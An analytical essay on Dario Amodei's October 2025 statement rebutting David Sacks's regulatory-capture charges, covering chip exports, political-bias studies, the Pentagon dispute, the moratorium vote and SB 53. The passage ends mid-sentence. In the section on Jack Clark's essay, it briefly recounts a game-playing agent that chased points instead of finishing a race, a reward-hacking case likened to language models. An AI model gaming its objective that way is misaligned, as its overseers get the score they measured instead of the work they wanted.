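# Dario Amodei's October 2025 statement on Anthropic and American AI leadership

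## The accusations and Amodei's answer

On 21 October 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote it to answer what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. Most of those claims came from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who a week earlier had accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that favours it. The dispute was partly about party politics and old remarks, and partly about whether states such as California should regulate advanced AI while Congress has passed no law of its own.

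Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Amodei founded it with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after they had worked together at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Another co-founder, Jack Clark, leads its policy work. He started out as a technology journalist and later, as Ingram (2025) notes in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, became head of policy at OpenAI. Sacks is a venture capitalist whom Gizmodo described as the Trump administration's "Crypto and AI Czar" and a special government employee, a status for temporary or part-time advisers. According to PYMNTS, he played a major role in the AI Action Plan, the AI policy programme the administration issued in July 2025.

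Sacks's main charge was regulatory capture, in which a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, here by winning rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one, so a firm that already employs lawyers and safety researchers can easily meet a requirement that could put a startup out of business. Fortune (2026) later described the suspicion that Anthropic was pushing for rules only it could easily meet, which would remove competition from startups and from open-source models (those that anyone can download and run).

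### From Clark's essay to "Woke AI"

The dispute began with a talk Clark gave at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He posted the text on Monday 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. But with AI, he argued, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that some people were spending a great deal of money to convince the public otherwise.

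Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go, but also "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He gave an example from 2016, when he and Amodei wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat drove in circles, hitting the same high-score barrel and setting itself on fire each time, because that earned more points. Clark saw no real difference between the boat and a language model that pursues some confusing stand-in for being helpful. He also pointed out that AI tools had begun to write parts of the code for their own successors, and that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs than earlier ones of behaving as though it were aware of being a tool.

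The essay's policy proposals are mild by comparison. Clark wanted AI companies to listen more to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he urged people to force companies like his own to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misbehaving systems. He did not propose licences or a state bill. A suspicious reader could still point out that Clark expected a public crisis and wrote that one "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", but he wanted disclosure in place before it came.

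Sacks answered on Tuesday 14 October in a two-sentence post on X, which Pietsch (2025) quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He wrote that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He did not cite any bill that Anthropic had initiated or any startup that had been harmed.

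Clark called the attack "perplexing" and described the company as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also replied to Sacks in a thread on X, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *AI #138 Part 2*. Clark wrote that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and that working with the startups among them had taught it that simple rules would help everyone, especially with a threshold to protect small companies. He compared disclosure about AI models to the labels on food and medicine, and thought the federal government was the best place to handle it. He defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring large frontier AI developers to publish their safety protocols, saying the law was a light measure that would produce evidence for later federal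 rules. Amodei repeated much of this in his statement a week later.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the core of Sacks's charge to be that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic, but thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere. thezvi quoted several people who thought the same, including an employee of OpenAI, a direct competitor. Clark's essay is itself decent evidence of his sincerity, because a company that only wanted to hinder its rivals could have chosen a less strange method than a speech about creatures in the dark.

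Attention then moved from Anthropic's motives to its loyalties. On 15 October the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee argued that the company's principles had made it a target, as the title of Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, puts it. Sacks denied this in a further post. The White House, he noted, had recently approved Claude for use across the government. In his telling Anthropic had picked the fight: its strategy, in words that Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) quoted, was to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration". Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI aligns with Trump while Anthropic fights regulation* (2025) listed the examples Sacks gave:

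- Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 election.
- Amodei had supported Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent.
- Anthropic had run op-eds against the administration's positions on state AI laws and on chip exports.
- Anthropic had hired several officials from the Biden administration.

"Don't whine to the media that you're being 'targeted'", Sacks added, when the White House had only stated a policy disagreement.

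Sacks objected to the hires for more than partisan reasons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that he saw the hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that Anthropic would not go along with his agenda. The hires were also connected to the charge of regulatory capture. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that the Biden administration planned to block AI startups and confine the industry to two or three companies under tight federal control. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site, Sacks criticised Anthropic's hires after Andreessen made this claim. If Andreessen was right, people from that administration would be natural allies for a company that hoped to be one of the two or three.

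Even so, the "foe" charge is hard to reconcile with the capture charge. A company that wants favourable rules does not usually antagonise the government that would write them, and thezvi, a fierce critic of Sacks, found the theory laughable partly for this reason. The theory makes more sense if Anthropic was working through the states instead, and Sriram Krishnan made that argument the same week. Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and a co-author of the AI Action Plan, shared one of Sacks's posts and attacked an "AI safety industrial complex". He accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He said these groups and the effective altruists (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long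 worried about AI) had been allies of the left and were angry at losing influence.

Most of Krishnan's criticism concerned safety organisations in general, and it was more substantive than Sacks's. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why the money for forecasts of AI progress came from such a narrow set of funders. He imagined someone in 1997 studying how Google's search algorithm might help people make biological weapons and deciding that search was a threat to mankind. Such people, he said, could have stopped a lot of technology and handed it to America's adversaries.

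Krishnan was describing believers, whereas Sacks had described a commercial plot. Sacks later moved some way towards Krishnan's view. By April 2026, after leaving his White House post, he allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. But MRC Free Speech America quoted him as still calling the result "a form of regulatory capture", because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This version is harder to rebut because it could be true even if Clark and Amodei are sincere. The dispute then depends on how much a given law would cost a small company.

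The last exchange before the statement took place on Monday 20 October. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in it. He also counted Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the good guys, and complained of other labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was missing from Hoffman's list, endorsed Sacks in one word, as Nolan recounted. Sacks then wrote, in a post quoted by Newsio (2025), that the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like ...". Trump's allies use "Woke AI" for models with a left-wing slant.

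### What Amodei wrote

Amodei published his answer the next day. He did not name Sacks, Krishnan, or Clark. The only politicians he named were Trump, Vice President JD Vance, and Senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, all Republicans.

He opened with the principle that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and said he strongly agreed with Vance's recent comments on AI. He noted that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, asked for "policy over politics" and said he would set the record straight. The first of the three main parts lists points of agreement with the administration: government contracts, praise for the AI Action Plan, attendance at official events and hiring from both parties. It ends with one disagreement, over a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the second part, Amodei says Anthropic prefers a single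 national standard for frontier AI, explains why it backed SB 53 anyway, and discusses startups and China. The third part is about political bias in AI models. He closed by promising to work with "anyone of any political stripe" and quoting Vance directly.

The quotation comes from an interview Vance gave on Thursday 16 October on Newsmax, a conservative channel, where Greta Van Susteren asked him about the future of AI and its effect on jobs. According to Gizmodo's *Looks Like JD Vance Didn't Get the Memo*, he first said that AI is "still in many cases very dumb". He then said it would probably both help and hurt, and that the aim should be to "maximize as much of the good" as possible while minimizing the harm. He gave new cures for diseases as an example of the good, and OpenAI's announcement two days earlier that it would let adults create erotica with ChatGPT as an example of the bad.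 The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Slams ChatGPT's 'Weird Porn' Venture* adds that he was also worried about surveillance, fraud and AI preying on children online.

Amodei quoted Vance accurately and kept the medical example, but he left out the remarks about erotica and about AI being dumb, the second of which would have conflicted with Clark's description of AI as a creature. He wrote of the quoted lines, "That perfectly captures our view", though nearly anyone could agree with them. In the reported remarks, Vance took no position on state laws, safety rules for frontier models or Anthropic, so they offer little support on any point where Sacks and Amodei disagreed. Quoting them was still politically useful, because it let Amodei show agreement with the vice president while contradicting the president's AI adviser.

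Most of the charges do get an answer, though sometimes to a slightly different question.

| Charge | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is a "foe" of the Trump administration | It works for the federal government, praised the AI Action Plan and opposed "a single proposed amendment" in the 2025 budget bill |
| It hires Biden officials | It hires Republicans and Democrats, and its advisory council includes former senior Trump officials |
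| It drives state regulation | It prefers a federal standard, but AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress |
| It harms startups | SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and startups are among its most important customers |
| It promotes "Woke AI" | Outside studies give no reason to single out its models as biased |

The exemption is a stronger answer about startups than the point about customers, because it directly affects who bears the burden of the law. Sacks's worry, at least as he later expressed it, was about new companies that might compete with Anthropic, and a startup that builds its product on Claude is not one of those. Anthropic could want thousands of such customers and still be glad if none of them trained a rival model.

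Sacks had called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation bills. Amodei defended the company's support for one of them but did not discuss how much the company had influenced the rest. thezvi did address that question, arguing that Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills and would oppose most of them if asked. On bias, Sacks's post of 20 October was about bringing in "Woke AI" through state law, but Amodei rebutted a slightly different claim, that Claude itself is unusually slanted.

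Amodei did not directly answer the charge of fear-mongering. The statement does not contain the word "fear" or the phrase "regulatory capture", and he neither defended Clark's essay nor distanced himself from it. He came closest in a line about "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", but he did not say what the risks were. He also did not mention that Anthropic's leaders think AI could be catastrophic, the belief Sacks had accused them of exploiting.

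Amodei also did not mention the "feudal warlord" remark or his support for Harris. He wrote instead that he and Trump had had "a good conversation" at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. The op-eds had covered two subjects, the moratorium and chip exports, and he acknowledged the first as a disagreement. On chip exports, he repeated his position that selling advanced American chips to China is the real danger to American leadership. He presented this as agreement with Cotton and Hawley and left out that he had been criticising the administration's handling of those exports.

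## Agreement with the Trump administration

Amodei responded to the charge that Anthropic was a "foe" of the Trump administration by listing things the company had done for or with it, including government contracts and the hiring of Republicans. He put the list under a heading about "alignment" with the administration "on key areas of AI policy".

Much of the list isn't about policy, though. Companies often sell to governments whose policies they dislike, and defence contractors keep working when the other party wins an election. Wanting America to lead in AI is also weak evidence of agreement, because almost everyone in American politics wants it. Support for particular policies would be better evidence against Sacks. Anthropic had expressed such support, mostly in documents it wrote months before the dispute, but those documents also contain objections that Amodei left out.

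### Contracts, events and advisers

The biggest contract Amodei lists is a "two-year, $200 million agreement" with the Pentagon to prototype frontier AI for national security. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the award on 14 July with a ceiling of $200 million, alongside awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI with the same ceiling. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that all four contracts were for two years. Anthropic could therefore have ended up with much less than $200 million, and the award doesn't show that the administration preferred it to its rivals.

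The $1 offer came in August, through the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. Under the published terms, each agency pays one dollar for up to a year of Claude, with technical help from Anthropic (GSA, 2025). Congress and the courts could join if they approved it themselves. OpenAI had made a similar offer first (Washington Technology, *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches*, 2025). GSA described the deal as direct support for the AI Action Plan, which calls for more federal use of AI, so in this case Anthropic was supporting the government's policy by selling to it. The deal also gave Anthropic a cheap way to find customers who might pay full price a year later.

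Amodei cited the government's use of Claude as evidence that Anthropic was not fighting the White House. Sacks had earlier cited it to show that the administration was not targeting the company. Amodei's inference seems reasonable, if limited. Claude was already running on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir, and a company committed to opposing the administration would probably not have volunteered for that work.

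Amodei is the only source for his "good conversation" with Trump at the Pennsylvania energy summit, but Anthropic's position on energy is well documented. In March, Anthropic (2025) sent proposals for the AI Action Plan to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. It predicted that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for the AI industry by then, with faster permits for power lines and data centres. The administration wanted much the same thing. Anthropic would benefit from cheap and plentiful electricity, but this is agreement on an actual policy, and Anthropic made its proposals seven months before Sacks's attack.

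The claim about advisers also holds up. Anthropic announced a national security advisory council in August, and Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists its eleven members. Three of them held senior posts in the first Trump administration:

- Patrick Shanahan was acting Secretary of Defense.
- Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration.
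- Josh Hodges was a senior director at the National Security Council.

The outside council, whose main job is to find national security uses for Claude, also includes the former Republican senator Roy Blunt, the former Democratic senator Jon Tester, and at least three people who served in the Biden administration. But Sacks had complained about people Anthropic employed, and the council probably has less say over the company's lobbying than its policy staff do. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had hired "Republicans and Democrats alike", but he gave no names or numbers, so readers can't tell how even the split is.

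### What Anthropic thought of the AI Action Plan

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "publicly praised" the AI Action Plan. Anthropic did so in July, on the day the White House released the plan. It applauded the promise of faster permits for data centres and energy, called several of the proposals for federal adoption of AI "closely aligned" with its own, and backed retraining for workers who lose their jobs. It also described the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks as "appropriate and excellent", and singled out research into interpretability (how a model works internally) and into how to control AI systems.

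Some of this praise was for policies Anthropic had requested. In March it had urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. The administration kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan affirmed its work on national security testing. Anthropic had also actively supported wider use of AI, proposing that the government identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI tools to all of them. Sacks had played a major role in the plan, so some of the praise was for his work.

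Anthropic stated two large reservations in the opening paragraph of its response. First, it wanted the law to require leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, and it "would have liked to see the report do more on this topic". It preferred a single national standard but repeated its opposition to blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act. Second, although it agreed with the plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, it objected to the administration's recent reversal on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

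"Publicly praised" is therefore accurate but omits Anthropic's criticism, which mattered most in October. Amodei acknowledged disagreeing with the administration only over the moratorium. Readers would not learn from his statement that Anthropic had found the administration's main AI document lacking on transparency, or that it had openly criticised a decision on chip exports.

Amodei could also have cited his September remarks in Washington, which Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* described as favouring the administration's relaxed approach to regulation. Nextgov didn't quote the remarks, so it's hard to know how far he went.

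### Chips and China

Sacks and his allies argued that state regulation could slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Amodei replied that the "real risk" was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves". (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave the full argument to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he said that a country needs energy, talent and computing power to compete at the frontier. China has a large pool of engineers and plenty of energy. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. Its serious weakness is chips. Chhabra put the best American designs at about four times the capability of the best Chinese-made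 ones, and thought that probably about a hundred times as many were produced. If that's right, American chip sales to China would relieve the one shortage that holds its developers back.

The H20 is a harder case, because Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market and it is weaker than the company's best chips. Anthropic conceded in July that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20. But no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory speed, which limits how much a model can do when answering a question, because the model has to move a lot of data in and out of memory. Newer models also perform better when they have more computing power to work through a problem. Anthropic had said in March that fast text generation helps with training too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many attempts at a task and learn from the good ones.

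The usual argument for selling the chips is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Chhabra thought China's leaders would accept that dependence only until they could make enough chips of their own. That seems plausible, but it's a forecast about Chinese policy. The case for export controls also depends heavily on how long China would take to catch up without American chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, since Chinese developers compete with it.

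The argument also doesn't fully answer Sacks, because a state law could slow American companies down even if chip exports are the greater danger. Amodei ranked the two risks without estimating the risk from state law. He did have some grounds for calling it small, since SB 53 applies only to the largest developers.

The administration's policy on chip sales to China moved back and forth. In March 2025 Anthropic asked it to restrict the H20, which the existing rules did not cover. It did so, then reversed the decision in July. By December it had ruled out sales of the much stronger Blackwell chips. Chhabra called this "a critical step forward" and urged the administration to keep restricting the H200, which is close to Blackwell in performance. Six days later Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going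 to the US government. Anthropic and the administration therefore already disagreed about chip sales when Amodei published his statement, and the disagreement grew afterwards. It did not follow party lines. Two Republican senators sided with Amodei, and Chhabra told the subcommittee that the Biden administration had been too slow to protect America's lead.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company limiting sales of its services to "PRC-controlled companies". Chhabra made the narrower claim that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to bar both access from places such as China and companies anywhere that are majority-owned from those places. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy Claude. Chhabra's wording is more defensible, because refusing to serve China already shuts out most Chinese-controlled firms, and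 OpenAI did not offer its services there either. Both men relied on Anthropic's own account for the claim that no competitor did the same. Neither said how much revenue the company had given up.

### Political bias

On "Woke AI", Amodei wrote that the claim that Anthropic's models are "uniquely politically biased" was "directly contradicted by the data". He cited two outside studies.

David Rozado did the first for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested 20 chat models in four ways:

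- He compared the models' wording with phrases typical of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases for each party.
- He had another AI model label their policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- He measured how warmly they wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists.
- He gave them three political questionnaires, ten times each.

Rozado then converted the four sets of results to a common scale and averaged them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model at the time, ranked sixth least biased. xAI's Grok ranked second, OpenAI's GPT-4o 17th and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 19th. Even the least biased models leaned moderately left, and Rozado warned that a different mix of methods might change the ranking.

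Amodei summarised this by saying that Claude was less biased than models "from most of the other major providers". That is fair if one compares each company's leading model, but not if one compares each company's highest-ranked model, because small, freely downloadable models from Google, Meta and Mistral all ranked above Claude. I wouldn't give those small models too much credit.

Small models often answer political questions incoherently, and incoherent answers average out near the centre. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, showed how this can happen on the Political Compass, one of the questionnaires Rozado used. They gave it to eight models, not including Claude, in 300 set-ups each, and found that the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all changed the scores considerably.

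The second study, from Stanford and Dartmouth in May 2025, measured how biased the models seem to their users. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, followed by xAI's. Google's seemed the least slanted, and OpenAI's seemed about four times as slanted as Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives average scores of -0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and -0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, places Anthropic "somewhere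 in the middle".

The two studies disagree sharply about Google and xAI, partly because they tested different versions of the models. But neither ranks Claude among the most biased models, so they support Amodei's claim that there was "no reason to single out Anthropic". They don't show that Claude is neutral, which he didn't claim. His claim that newer models were making "rapid progress" is weaker, because he cited only Anthropic's own tests for it.

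Three weeks later, Anthropic released a method for scoring how even-handedly a model treats opposing political views. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported a score of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, slightly behind Gemini and Grok and ahead of GPT-5, while Fortune (2025) reported 94% for Claude. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, objected to companies grading themselves. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) wrote that AI models' ratings of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans, and that in his team's rerun that summer, every major model except Gemini still leaned noticeably left.

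*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a further test, which The Washington Post ran in June 2026, of how often models gave only left-leaning arguments. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 57%. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, so the percentages probably overstate how one-sided the models are in normal use, and the comparison between companies is more useful.

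| Company | Rank in Rozado's study (1 = least biased of 20) | Perceived left slant, Stanford study | Even-handedness, Anthropic's test | Left-only answers, Post test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | In the middle | 95% | 43% |
| Google | 19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Lowest | 97% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 17 (GPT-4o) | Highest | 89% | 80% |
| xAI | 2 (Grok Beta) | Second highest | 96% | 40% |

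### The break with the Pentagon

Four months after the statement, the defence work that Amodei had listed first led to a much worse dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed at the end of February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also called the company a "supply-chain risk", which would stop other contractors from using Claude in their military work.

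In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'*, Ma (2026) recounts how Amodei defended the refusal, saying that Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the military's uses. He argued that AI had made some kinds of surveillance practical that the law had never needed to forbid. He did not rule out autonomous weapons permanently, but he thought current models were too unpredictable to run them without a human. He said that Congress, not a private company, should eventually settle such questions.

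The break shows that the contracts were weak evidence of agreement on policy. Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together for months while holding incompatible views about who decides what Claude may do. The break doesn't show that Amodei was insincere in October. He had written that "there are products we will not build and risks we will not take", and refusing a powerful customer fits that better than it fits a purely commercial strategy. The break also doesn't vindicate Sacks, whose complaint was about state regulation and startups, neither of which was at issue in the dispute.

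The government made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have since split over it. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full court a month earlier to rehear the case.

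## State laws, SB 53 and a national standard

Amodei's defence of SB 53 has four steps:

1. One federal standard is better than different rules in every state.
2. The moratorium would have stopped states from acting without putting federal rules in their place.
3. AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress.
4. A narrow state law is therefore justified in the meantime.

A federal standard can be worse than a patchwork of state laws if it is weak and overrides stronger ones. Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* raised this objection to Amodei's proposal, arguing that a federal law mostly about transparency could undermine states that were trying to stop particular abuses. Whether a uniform standard is good depends on what it contains, and the statement says very little about that.

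The moratorium came with no federal rules, but it covered only laws aimed specifically at AI, so general laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also thought Amodei was making the wrong comparison. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quotes him as saying that the leading state proposals included audits and sometimes criminal penalties, so the alternative to the moratorium was much more intrusive than a few transparency laws.

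The speed of AI progress is a reason to act early, but also to avoid detailed rules that will soon be out of date. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) makes the second point, warning that methods for testing models become outdated within months. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by letting companies write their own safety protocols.

The most serious objection to a state law is that one large state can set rules for the whole country. Amodei argued that California had reason to act because most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there, but the same fact explains why Krishnan worried about laws spreading from California. A company can't sensibly follow one safety protocol in California and another in Texas, and Texans can't vote for California's legislators. This matters less when a law requires companies to publish information, which people elsewhere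 can read for free, than when it decides which models they may release, because that decision affects everyone.

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome and could make models harder to understand. SB 53 addresses part of this problem because it does not apply where federal law preempts it. But it doesn't prevent other states from writing their own versions, as New York has done.

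### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

The House passed a ten-year ban on state and local governments enforcing AI-specific laws. Senate Republicans had to change it because they were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. According to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025), their new text tied the ban to funding by offering $500 million for AI infrastructure, through the federal broadband programme, to states that paused their AI rules.

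The two sides disagreed about how voluntary the pause was. Senator Ted Cruz's committee insisted that only states taking some of the new $500 million had to accept it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. But according to a critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the text would freeze the whole $42.45 billion broadband programme until states certified that they were complying, which, if correct, would have made refusing very expensive.

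Cruz then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the measure, to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes how the deal collapsed during a 27-hour session of votes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to adopt an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell whose entire operative text was "Strike section 40012". Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted against it.

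Amodei reported the vote correctly, but it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Cruz voted to strike the measure he had championed. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she objected largely to blocking state laws before federal ones were in place. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work on a new federal framework. Her examples of useful state laws were about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, not frontier models.

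Opposition from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general is better evidence that people wanted to keep state powers, though it doesn't show that they would have supported SB 53. The vote does help Amodei make the narrower argument that opposing the moratorium did not make Anthropic a partisan enemy of the administration, since all but one Senate Republican ended up voting to remove it.

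### The federal standard Amodei proposed

While the Senate was still debating the moratorium, Amodei suggested an alternative in a New York Times op-ed on 5 June 2025, which The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* summarises. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asked the White House and Congress for a national transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and explain what they were doing about the risks. States could pass narrow transparency laws, which the federal standard could later supersede. The op-ed contains nearly all of the October argument, so Amodei did not invent that argument in response to Sacks.

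Anthropic published a more detailed version, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, on 7 July, six days after the Senate vote. It would have required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including models helping with biological or nuclear weapons or acting against their developers' intentions. Developers would also have published a system card with each new model, summarising the tests and their results. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties, but only after giving the company 30 days to fix a violation. The government would not have tested models or had the power to block them.

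Anthropic offered this for use at the "federal, state, or international level", so it could serve as a template for California as well as Congress. SB 53 ended up resembling it closely.

### What SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's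 control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision.

Suppose two companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold. One earned $490 million last year and the other earned $510 million.

| Duty | $490 million | $510 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results |
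| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 15 days |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

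Amodei's statement that the law exempts companies below $500 million, "therefore only applying to the very largest AI companies", is not quite right. The smaller company in the example is exempt from the expensive duties and the fines, but it still has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, and its employees can sue if it retaliates against them for reporting dangers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) had pointed out in September that developers meeting only the computing threshold would have to produce a more limited report.

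The difference would affect very few startups, because hardly any train models that large. A company that builds an app on Claude has no obligations under the law. On the most natural reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has none either, since a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. It did so in July, suggesting a cutoff of around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was still saying that the computing threshold determined who was covered, so the revenue cutoff seems to have been added fairly late. The legislature amended the bill on 5 September, and Anthropic endorsed it three days later. The final cutoff was five times the revenue figure Anthropic had suggested,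 so SB 53 exempts some companies that Anthropic's revenue cutoff would have covered.

### Does the capture charge hold up?

Sacks's charge is right only if Anthropic seeks rules that burden its rivals more than itself, and seeks them for that reason.

Anthropic was more involved in SB 53 than the statement suggested. In a December 2026 post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had produced an earlier, stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill. He said the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would support it or stay neutral. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying weakened the law. Others helped shape the bill too, since three advocacy groups sponsored it and a working group set up by California's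 governor had recommended much of what it contains.

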